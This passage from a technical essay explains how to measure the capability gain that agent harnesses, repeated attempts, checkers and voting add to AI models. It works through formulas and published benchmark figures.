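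The *ratio of scores* fits searches where attempts are plentiful and only successes count, such as scanning thousands of programs for security flaws. Raising the success rate from 1% to 2% halves the number of attempts needed to find each flaw, even though the failure rate only falls from 99% to 98%.

The *odds ratio* is the most useful of the five for comparing harnesses tested on models of different strength, because it has no upper limit. It is also the least intuitive, and readers easily mistake an odds ratio of 6 for six times as many solved tasks.

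The *share of the gap closed* is the system's gain divided by the largest gain possible, so calculating it requires knowing the highest achievable score. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 78%, which closed 62% of the gap to a perfect score. If faulty graders made one task in ten impossible to pass, the highest achievable score would be 90%, and the same rise would have closed 75% of the gap.

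The measures also combine differently when a developer adds several parts in turn. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on building electrical circuits in the game Minecraft. Gemini 3 Pro solved 26.0% of the tasks in Claude Code, 52.5% with human-written hints about what to investigate, and 64.0% with both the hints and a sub-agent that ran experiments. The differences can be added (26.5 + 11.5 = 38 points) and the factors can be multiplied (2.02 × 1.22 = 2.46). The shares of the gap to 100% that each addition closed, 36% and then 24%, can't be added or multiplied to get the combined share of 51%, because the second is a share of only the gap that remained after the first addition.

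Whatever measure a tester prefers, they should publish both scores and the number of tasks, so that readers can calculate the others.

### When the baseline is zero

On a set of 100 bugs, GPT-5-nano scored 0 from a single prompt and 31 in mini-SWE-agent, so the amplification factor and the odds ratio are both undefined. The other three measures are still defined. The difference is 31 points, the ratio of error rates is 0.69, and the share of the gap closed is 31%.

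When the baseline solves 0 of 100 tasks and the system solves 31, a common correction is to add half a task to each count of successes and failures, which gives an odds ratio of 91. Adding a whole task gives 46, so the result depends largely on the correction. Reporting "0 of 100 against 31 of 100" is more honest. It is better still to add a stronger baseline, such as a minimal loop, that solves at least some of the tasks. A perfect score causes a similar problem because it makes the odds ratio infinite.

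### Cost per solved task

None of the five measures includes money. The simplest one that does is

cost per solved task = total spending on all attempts / number of tasks solved.

The spending has to include failed attempts. The costs quoted earlier for GPT-4 Turbo, $0.13 with a single prompt and $1.67 in SWE-agent, are averages over the bugs it solved. If failures cost the same as successes, the single-prompt attempts cost $39 in total and solved eight bugs, or about $4.90 per solved bug. The SWE-agent attempts cost $501 and solved 54, or about $9.30 each. The real figure for SWE-agent may be higher, because a failing run could continue until it had spent $4.

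A system with an amplification factor of 6.7 roughly doubled the price of a solved bug. It can still be worth buying, because it solved 46 bugs that the single prompt couldn't solve at any price the experiment tested. The relevant number for a buyer is the extra spending divided by the extra tasks solved, which here is $462 / 46, or about $10 per additional bug. The buyer can compare that with what a programmer would charge.

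A system can lower its cost per solved task by giving up early on difficult tasks, so the figure is misleading without the pass rate beside it.

### Time horizon as a unit

A pass rate depends on how hard the tester's tasks happen to be. Time horizons avoid part of this problem by measuring difficulty in human working time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying experts to do it. They then run the agent six times on each task and fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the length of a task to the agent's chance of success. On a logarithmic scale of task length, the curve is

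p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, β is how steeply success falls with length, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The gain from a system is then the multiple h₁ / h₀.

This multiple can be converted to an odds ratio if the system leaves β unchanged. The odds of success in the formula are (h / t)^β, so the odds ratio is (h₁ / h₀)^β at every task length. With β = 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds, and an odds ratio of 6 corresponds to a horizon six times as long. With β = 0.5, the same odds ratio corresponds to a horizon 36 times as long. If the system changes β, the multiple for the 50% horizon will differ from the multiple for the 80% horizon, which METR also publishes.

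A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, and the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

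The time horizon is also a fairly imprecise unit. METR put the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. Running two harnesses on the same tasks removes some of this uncertainty, but a 20% gain would still be hard to detect. The tasks are also becoming too easy for the strongest models, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set.

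### Separate scores for model and harness

When tasks differ in difficulty, even an odds ratio understates a harness's effect on each task if it is calculated from overall pass rates, and the wider the differences, the larger the understatement. For example, a model might solve 90% of the tasks in the easy half of a test and 10% in the hard half, for an overall score of 50%. A harness that multiplies the odds of success by 6 on every task would raise those rates to 98% and 40%, and the overall score to 69%. The odds ratio calculated from the overall scores would be only 2.2.

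Item response theory, the statistical method behind exams such as the SAT, avoids this by estimating a difficulty for every task. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted it to coding agents. In their version, the chance that model m in harness s solves task j is

P = σ(θₘ + θₛ − βⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θₘ is the model's ability, θₛ the harness's ability and βⱼ the task's difficulty. (This β is unrelated to the slope of METR's curve.) All three are measured in log-odds, so replacing a harness with one that scores 1 higher multiplies the odds of success on every task by e, or about 2.7. The harness in the example above would score ln 6, or about 1.8, higher than no harness.

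Splitting ability into a model part and a harness part also lets researchers combine leaderboards. Different leaderboards rarely test the same pairing of model and harness, but they often share one or the other, which makes it possible to put their scores on a common scale. Ge and colleagues combined public results from four coding benchmarks, covering 74 models and 72 harnesses.

The model scores ranged from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. RAG, the leaderboards' name for a single prompt with retrieved files, had the lowest harness score, −2.95. SWE-agent scored −0.71, which is 2.25 higher and corresponds to an odds ratio of about 9.5. This roughly agrees with the odds ratio of 10.7 calculated from GPT-4 Turbo's overall SWE-bench scores, which were 1.31% with RAG and 12.47% with SWE-agent.

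Only differences between harnesses' scores, or between models' scores, are meaningful, because adding 1 to every model's score and subtracting 1 from every harness's would leave all the predictions unchanged. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that a harness makes models worse.

One reason to trust these scores is that the method predicted results for pairings it hadn't seen. On SWE-bench Verified, it ranked a random successful attempt above a random failed one 93% of the time, compared with 85% for a guess based only on how often other agents solved the task. The model scores also correlated very strongly (r = 0.974) with scores from a single fixed harness, Terminus 2, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the average model in that data had been run in only three harnesses, one of which was Terminus 2.

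The individual harness scores are much less reliable. Of the 72 harnesses, 46 appear only once, and those that appear with a strong model tend to score high. Claude Code scored −0.71, slightly below mini-SWE-agent at −0.46. Ge and colleagues found this surprising, but Claude Code has results on only one of the four benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and Opus 4.5 did better there in several other harnesses than in Claude Code.

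The formula also assumes that a harness helps every model equally, in log-odds. On CORE-Bench, however, switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points and lowered Opus 4.1's by almost 10. The formula gives each harness a single score, so it can't produce both results. Ge and colleagues chose addition because it predicted best of the formulas they tested, but only by a tiny margin. Using only the higher of the two abilities gave 0.937 on the same ranking measure, compared with 0.939 for the sum. Good predictions therefore don't establish that abilities really add. Ge and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail as developers train models alongside specialised harnesses.

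A broader doubt about the method is that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which the standard estimation methods were designed, as Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* Running every model in every harness on the same tasks, as *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) does for research agents, is a cleaner approach than combining leaderboards. Without such a design or a separate harness term, an "ability" estimated from agent results partly reflects the harness, as the Stanford AIMS Lab notes.

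### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare techniques that researchers had tested on different benchmarks. They converted each improvement into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The *compute-equivalent gain* is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. In principle, the calculation has four steps:

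1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C.

The third step is the difficult one because hardly anyone can train a large model just to find out. Davidson and colleagues applied two shortcuts to published results and ran no experiments of their own.

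One shortcut is to find a small model that, with the technique, beats a larger model from the same family without it. In one experiment, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a copy trained as a checker chose the best. Together they beat the 175-billion-parameter version working without a checker, though that version had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The technique's gain is therefore equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute, but running the smaller model this way took about 200 times as much compute per problem.

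The other shortcut is to fit a curve of score against compute and read C′ off it. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and k times the compute adds d points, then a technique that adds g points has a gain of k^(g/d). For example, a better way of training such checkers added about 8 points on a maths benchmark where 200 times the compute had added 20, so its gain is 200^(8/20), a factor of about 8.

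This formula also shows why some estimates are enormous. If a harness adds 20 points, its gain is 10 when tenfold compute also adds 20 points on that benchmark, but 10,000 when tenfold compute adds only 5. A very high figure may mean that the technique is excellent, or just that extra training barely helps on those tasks.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues found gains above 5 for most of the techniques they surveyed and above 20 for some. Preparing a model for a technique typically took less than 1% of its original training compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported this to policymakers as an improvement of roughly 5 times, although 5 was closer to the minimum for most techniques.

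The figure is based on little evidence about harnesses, however. Most of the survey concerns fine-tuning, prompting, and choosing among many answers. It has three entries for scaffolding, two of which lack the data for an estimate. The third is LATS, a harness that explores possible actions as a branching tree. GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS is above 10, but LATS uses roughly 80 times as much computation per problem.

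#### What the estimates assume

The method assumes that the models being compared belong to one family and that their developers divided compute well between model size and training data. A poor division can distort the estimate considerably. For chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, Davidson and colleagues estimated gains of about 9 or more on several benchmarks, using Google's PaLM models. But the largest PaLM had too little training data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was and so inflated the estimates. With newer models from Anthropic, the estimates on seven of eight benchmarks fell to between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and the formula produced a meaningless 0.05. The newer benchmarks were also different and mostly less mathematical, so training data may not account for the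 whole drop.

The method also assumes that a bare model could do the task with enough training. No amount of training lets a model without tools run a program or browse the web, so C′ does not exist for tasks that require either. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest comparing two harnesses rather than a harness and a bare model. This is sensible, but the resulting number no longer measures what the whole system adds.

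Even on tasks that need no outside tools, an equivalent may not exist for every kind of model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained student models to do without a harness what a teacher model did with one. Students of the same size always performed worse than their teachers, but larger students, longer reasoning or simpler harnesses narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also proves that a harness that carries out a search can compute things that models limited to short reasoning cannot. The proof assumes NL ⊄ TC⁰, a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. It implies, roughly, that circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot solve some search problems, such as finding a path through a network. If the conjecture holds, more training would never enable the same short-reasoning model to match the harness on such tasks.

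#### Later estimates

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, gives the best-known later estimate. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models and found that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its training compute to match o1 on GPQA-Diamond. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. Results for Claude suggested that about half of the effect came from training the model to reason and half from letting it think for longer, which can take 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Only the gain from longer thinking resembles a gain from outside the network, and even that doesn't come from a harness in the sense of tools and checks.

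*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) studied improvements in training methods, but two of its findings call for caution in using this measure. The combined effect of several improvements was 7.9, well below the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate effects. Gains also depended on scale. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over an older design was about 8 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a higher one. A compute-equivalent gain is therefore better written as a function of compute than as one number.

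None of these estimates isolates the effect of a modern agent harness. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in 2026, says that existing estimates don't fully capture even the improvements from later stages of training, because too little compute data is public. For today's coding agents, pass rates, odds ratios and costs are much more reliable measures of the gain than any conversion into compute.

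### Averaging over tasks

Testers often calculate an amplification factor for each group of tasks and then average the factors. This can make a loss look like a gain. Suppose a harness raises a model's score from 1% to 5% on 100 hard tasks and lowers it from 80% to 60% on 100 easy ones. The factors are 5 and 0.75, which average 2.9, even though the model solved 81 tasks without the harness and 65 with it.

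Averaging ratios can make each of two harnesses look better than the other. If harness X scores 10% on one group and 40% on another, and harness Y scores 20% on both, then Y's score divided by X's is 2 on the first group and 0.5 on the second, which averages 1.25. X's score divided by Y's is 0.5 on the first and 2 on the second, which also averages 1.25.

The geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n ratios) fixes this contradiction because it gives 1 in both directions. But in the first example it still gives 1.9 for a harness that solved fewer tasks, because the small group of newly solved hard tasks dominates the mean.

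Compute-equivalent gains are especially hard to average because they vary so widely. For the maths and science training that turned PaLM into Minerva, Davidson and colleagues estimated gains of 1,700, 67, 5 and 5 on four benchmarks. The mean is 444, the geometric mean is 41 and the median is 36, and none of these describes any of the four results well. Davidson and colleagues thought some of their Minerva estimates were implausibly high, which is another reason not to let one of them determine an average.

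The safest approach is to average the scores first, with weights that match the work the system will do, and then calculate one ratio. If the groups behave very differently, reporting them separately is better.

### One system, the average system or the best one found

All of these formulas take p₁ as given, but "effective capability" can mean three different things, and writers rarely say which they mean.

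The score for *one named system* is B(M, H) for a specific harness and version. Nearly every published score is of this kind. For instance, Zhou and colleagues ran all their models in Claude Code and described the result as a reasonable proxy for current ability but not an upper bound. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 26.0% to 64.0% with more help, which supports their view that the result is not an upper bound, though part of that help was human knowledge about what to investigate.

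The *average over systems* is the mean of B(M, H) over a stated list of harnesses, with stated weights. It estimates how well a model will do in a typical harness. The model scores of Ge and colleagues are a refined version of this average. The result depends on which harnesses are on the list, so adding five poor ones lowers every model's average.

*The best system found within a budget.* This is the highest B(M, H) found with a stated amount of searching. It is the meaning that matters in tests for dangerous abilities.

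Comparing models by their score with one named system, their average across systems, or their best score can produce different rankings. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.1 beats Opus 4.5 by 51% to 42% with CORE-Agent. Opus 4.5 leads by 60% to about 46% when scores are averaged over CORE-Agent and Claude Code, and by 78% to 51% when each model's higher score is used.

When the gain is reported for the best system found, the budget has to include the search as well as the final run. The gain also depends on who does the searching. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models designed harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The harnesses GPT-5.4-mini designed for itself helped somewhat, but those designed by stronger models helped far more. The strongest harnesses worked partly by turning regularities of the benchmark into fixed procedures, including ordinary programs that solved part of the task,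 so there is little reason to expect the same gain elsewhere.

Choosing the best of many harnesses also favours those that scored well by luck. If a tester tries 20 equally good harnesses and reports the top score, that score will be higher than the same harness would get on new tasks. METR's procedure avoids this by choosing and adjusting the harness on a small development set of tasks, then measuring the time horizon on a separate, larger set. The result is still a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone with more time might find a better harness.

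## What series, parallel and hybrid arrangements should add in theory

An amplification factor of 2 would be excellent for some systems and poor for others, depending on how much their design should add. If we know how often one model call succeeds, we can use elementary probability to estimate roughly how often a chain of calls, a batch of parallel attempts or a mixture of both should succeed, and compare that with the measured score. Each calculation assumes some kind of independence, and most of these assumptions fail for real models, sometimes by a wide margin.

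### Chains, with and without a check

A task of n steps in series succeeds only if every step succeeds. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95, that is 36% for 20 steps and 13% for 40.

Now suppose the harness checks each step. The check catches a share c = 80% of errors, never raises a false alarm and allows one retry, which is as likely to succeed as the original try. A step then ends well if it is right immediately, or if it is wrong, the check catches it and the retry is right:

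p′ = p + (1 − p) · c · p = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988.

The 20-step chain now succeeds 79% of the time, an amplification factor of 2.2. The 40-step chain succeeds 62% of the time, a factor of 4.8. The general formula is

A = (p′ / p)ⁿ = (1 + (1 − p)c)ⁿ = 1.04ⁿ,

so the factor grows by 4% with every step although the model and the harness stay the same. At 100 steps it reaches 50, but by then the system succeeds only 30% of the time and the bare model 0.6%. A factor measured on long tasks can't be compared with one measured on short tasks.

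The horizon, which is the number of steps a model can complete with probability s, is a more stable measure because it doesn't depend on the task length the tester chooses. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the horizon as ln s / ln p, where p is the probability of getting each step right. For s = 50%, the horizon is 13.5 steps without the check and 57.4 with it, a ratio of 4.3.

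Real checks also raise false alarms. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, extends the formula to

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr,

where r is the share of caught errors that the system repairs, f is the share of correct steps that the check flags, and b is the share of those that the "correction" ruins. The check helps only if (1 − p)cr is larger than pfb. If our check flagged 10% of correct steps and the system ruined half of them, the 20-step chain would succeed 29% of the time, less than with no check at all.

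Dastidar also measured these rates in a company's test of its own product, an assistant that edits spreadsheets. The harness recalculates every formula, and a small trained model compares the results with the task. This check caught only about 20% of the failures, and the system repaired about 75% of those, rescuing 6 of about 41 failing tasks. False alarms did no damage. The rates are per task, but if they applied to each step of our 20-step chain, success would rise from 36% to 42% instead of 79%. When the large model that had edited the spreadsheet also did the checking, it rescued 2 tasks instead of 6. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a model is a poor judge of its own mistakes. That would violate the assumption that c is the same whichever model does the checking.

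### Why real chains depart from pⁿ

The probability that all n steps succeed is always the product of each step's chance of success given that every earlier step succeeded. The formula pⁿ replaces these conditional chances with a single p, which is risky, especially if p was measured by testing steps in isolation. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) points out that a success rate averaged over standalone inputs may not hold for the inputs that earlier stages produce.

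Sinha and colleagues tested whether p stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error, and accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. The researchers then edited the history. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors. Models that reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes, so this effect may matter less for current systems.

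Errors still cluster in agent work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software, computer use and science, and found that one wrong step made the next about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. This clustering doesn't reduce the chance of a flawless run, because it only affects steps after the first error, but it makes p easy to misjudge. If 5% of steps go wrong after a correct step and 60% after a wrong one, about 11% of steps in a long run are wrong. Putting p = 0.89 into the formula would then give a 10% chance of 20 flawless steps, but the true chance is 36%.

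In the same data, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake, which contradicts the assumption that any mistake is fatal. If our 20-step chain recovered at that rate, it would succeed 55% of the time rather than 36%. Recovery depended on the task and on how much feedback the environment gave, not on the harness. Programming agents often failed to notice their errors on their own but recovered because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem.

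It is hard to tell from success rates on tasks of different lengths whether p is constant. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies a continuous form of the chain formula to METR's data. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human working time, success falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon is a half-life. Later analyses fitted curves in which the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves can't establish that the risk declines within a task. Tasks differ in difficulty, and the long tasks that an agent solves are mostly the ones it finds easy, so the overall curve flattens even if the risk within each task is constant or rising.

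Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information by showing how much tasks differ. For five frontier models in one release of METR's data, Zhao's estimates are inconsistent with an average risk that stays constant or falls. That result relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and in another release it depends on how METR obtained the human times.

### Repeated attempts

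If k parallel attempts each succeed with probability p, at least one of them is right with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 0.2 and k = 10, this is 89%, a factor of 4.5. The factor cannot exceed the smaller of k and 1/p. Researchers call the share of tasks with at least one right attempt *coverage*. A system's success rate can match its coverage only if there is a way to identify the right answer among the attempts.

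The formula also assumes that every task is equally hard, which causes most of its error. Suppose a model averages 20% because it has a 40% chance of solving half the tasks on each attempt and can't solve the other half. Ten attempts then solve about 50% of the tasks, not the 89% the formula predicts. If the model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, ten attempts add nothing. The average alone therefore can't predict the gain.

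In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the bug-fixing benchmark, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250, beating the 43% of the best single-attempt system at the time. If the tasks had all been equally hard, five attempts would have been enough to reach 56%. Five DeepSeek attempts still solved more bugs than one attempt by GPT-4o, and cost $10.80 for the whole subset rather than $39.

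More recent data show similar shortfalls. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed Brown and colleagues' results on MATH, a set of competition problems, and found that Llama-3-8B almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) collects published results for agents that start from scratch on each attempt. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.4 nano eight times on each SWE-bench Verified task. *CUA-SWE* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra three attempts at 29 game-programming tasks.

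| Model or agent | One attempt | Attempts | Coverage if tasks were equally hard | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite (Brown and colleagues) | 15.9% | 5 | 58% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH (Iyengar) | 27% | 10 | 96% | 61% |
| OpenHands (*Why Retrying Fails*) | 26.8% | 5 | 79% | 44.1% |
| USEagent (*Why Retrying Fails*) | 33.2% | 5 | 87% | 49.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, game tasks (*CUA-SWE*) | 37.9% | 3 | 76% | 62.1% |
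| GPT-5.4 nano, SWE-bench Verified (Sunkaraneni and colleagues) | 67.0% | 8 | almost 100% | 79.0% |

Coverage often keeps rising slowly over a very large number of attempts, because many benchmarks contain problems whose success rates are small but vary widely. Each tenfold increase in attempts then solves a fixed fraction of the remaining problems, rather than nearly all of them, and problems with a success rate of zero are never solved.

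Retries inside the same conversation are also dependent because the model can see its failed attempts. *Why Retrying Fails* argues that these failures contaminate later attempts. The coding agent Verdent went from 76.1% to 81.2% in three consecutive attempts, while the formula for independent attempts gives 98.6%. The paper accounts for the gap with a model in which errors are about seven times as likely on a retry. But the agents that started afresh fell short of the formula by even more, purely because tasks differ in difficulty. Verdent's two scores are therefore not enough to tell whether its gap came from contamination or from differences in task difficulty.

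### When the checker makes mistakes

A real checker rejects some right answers and accepts some wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and p is again 0.2. An attempt is right and accepted with probability a = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. It is accepted at all with probability s = 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Among accepted answers, the share of right ones is therefore

a / s = 0.18 / 0.26 = 69%.

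More attempts make it more likely that the checker accepts something, but they don't make an accepted attempt more likely to be correct. Iyengar proves that if the system makes N attempts and submits a random accepted one, it succeeds with probability (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s is the chance that an attempt is accepted and a is the chance that it is both correct and accepted. Ten attempts give 66%, and no number of attempts gives more than a/s, which is 69% here.

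With a single attempt, the same formula gives 18%, below the 20% without a checker, because the system throws away some right answers and has nothing to replace them with. Iyengar found this effect in real data, where a checking model lowered a coding agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 32.5% to 25.1% when there was only one attempt to judge. Strict checking helped when there were four or more attempts.

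Odds make the ceiling easier to understand. Before checking, there is one right answer for every four wrong ones. The checker accepts right answers nine times as readily as wrong ones, which raises the odds to nine right answers for every four wrong. Requiring approval from a second, independent checker of the same quality would multiply the odds by nine again and raise the ceiling to 95%. If the second checker accepts all the wrong answers that the first accepts, it adds nothing. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the cases in between, where the limit depends on the errors that a model tends to make and its checkers miss.

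Such blind spots are common in some fields. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, another set of maths problems, were accepted by at least six of eight judging models. Asking for nine verdicts instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and had almost no effect on the final score. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine verdicts added between 1.2 and 4.8 points.

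The main finding of *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) is that an imperfect checker limits how much repeated attempts can add. The study checked programs for HumanEval's problems with the original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Several weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. Extra attempts could also do harm, because the easy problems were solved early and programs that passed on the remaining hard ones were more likely to be wrong. If accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that analysis.

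Iyengar reports a finding that sounds like the opposite, that tests accept a larger share of wrong programs when the model is stronger. HumanEval's tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because a strong model's mistakes are more plausible, but it makes so few that most of its accepted programs are right. A checker's error rates depend on the model as well as the harness, so testers have to measure them again when the model changes.

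Good selection can still recover much of the coverage. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' experiment, a selector without access to the benchmark's hidden tests discarded attempts that a critic rejected, then compared the rest in pairs. It scored 76.4%, closing 78% of the gap between a single attempt (67.0%) and coverage (79.0%). Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to locate mistakes and used it to pick the best of several runs. Scores rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench. Across the two studies, selection multiplied scores by 1.03 to 1.14, far less than the textbook factor of 4.5, partly because the models were already solving most of the tasks.

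### Majority voting

Voting needs no checker, but it works only when the right answer is the most popular one. On a question with two possible answers, if each vote is independently right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This is 89.6% for p = 0.8 and 10.4% for p = 0.2. If half the tasks have p = 0.8 and half have p = 0.2, the average is 50%, the same as for one answer. The gain on the easy half and the loss on the hard half cancel for any odd number of votes. A perfect checker choosing among ten answers would score 95% on the same tasks.

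When tasks are less symmetrical, adding votes can raise the score at first and then lower it. If p = 0.8 for half the tasks and 0.4 for the other half, a single answer is right 60% of the time and a majority vote of five is right 63% of the time, but the score then falls towards 50% with more votes. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) worked out the theory for two-answer questions in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* and observed the rise and fall with GPT-3.5 on physics questions.

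When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win even if p is below 50%, provided that the wrong votes are scattered. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) analyses the case of three options. With p = 0.4, a large vote succeeds if the wrong answers split 0.3 and 0.3, and fails if they all agree. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that, in general, voting accuracy converges to the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. On the other problems, each additional vote makes the wrong result more certain, even as coverage rises.

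Experiments are consistent with this limit. On MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised Llama-3-8B's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy with the best of Brown and colleagues' selection methods, which included voting, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting raised two small models' average scores on 198 hard science problems from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, but lowered accuracy on more than half of the problems. Stronger selection methods also have limited room to improve on voting. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), the vote was right 78.4% of the time, and when it was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases.

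Polling different models may not solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

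*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a rough correction that counts N votes with correlation ρ as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. With ρ = 0.3, 15 votes count as about 2.9, and no number of votes is equivalent to more than about 3.3. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested how much such corrections matter, using 174,384 votes by 28 models on yes-or-no questions. Assuming independence predicted the committees' losses fairly well (R² = 0.84), and including the correlations raised R² to 0.97.

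### Voting at every step

Voting is most powerful inside a chain, where a small improvement per step multiplies. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, let the system sample answers for each step until one answer leads by k votes. In the worst case, where all wrong votes go to one rival, the step succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

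For p = 0.95 and k = 3, per-step accuracy is 99.985%, which would raise the success rate of our 20-step chain from 36% to 99.7%, using about 3.3 calls per step. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length.

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1-mini received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. With k = 3, the system completed the puzzle without error. If the model made one error per thousand moves, the same chain without voting would succeed with probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. The amplification factor would then have more than 450 digits, mostly because the puzzle is so long.

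The method assumes that the right answer is more common than any wrong one at every step, and that errors in different votes are independent. The second assumption held only roughly, as some steps produced repeated errors and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding overlong or badly formatted answers reduced these repeated errors. The task also suited the method unusually well, since it had a known strategy, obvious steps and answers that could be matched exactly.

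In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) applied step-wise voting to Checkers Jumping, a less forgiving puzzle in which two rows of n pieces have to swap places. They also gave the model the strategy. The table shows GPT-5.2's success rates.

| Pieces per side | Moves | One call per step | Voting at each step | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
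| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

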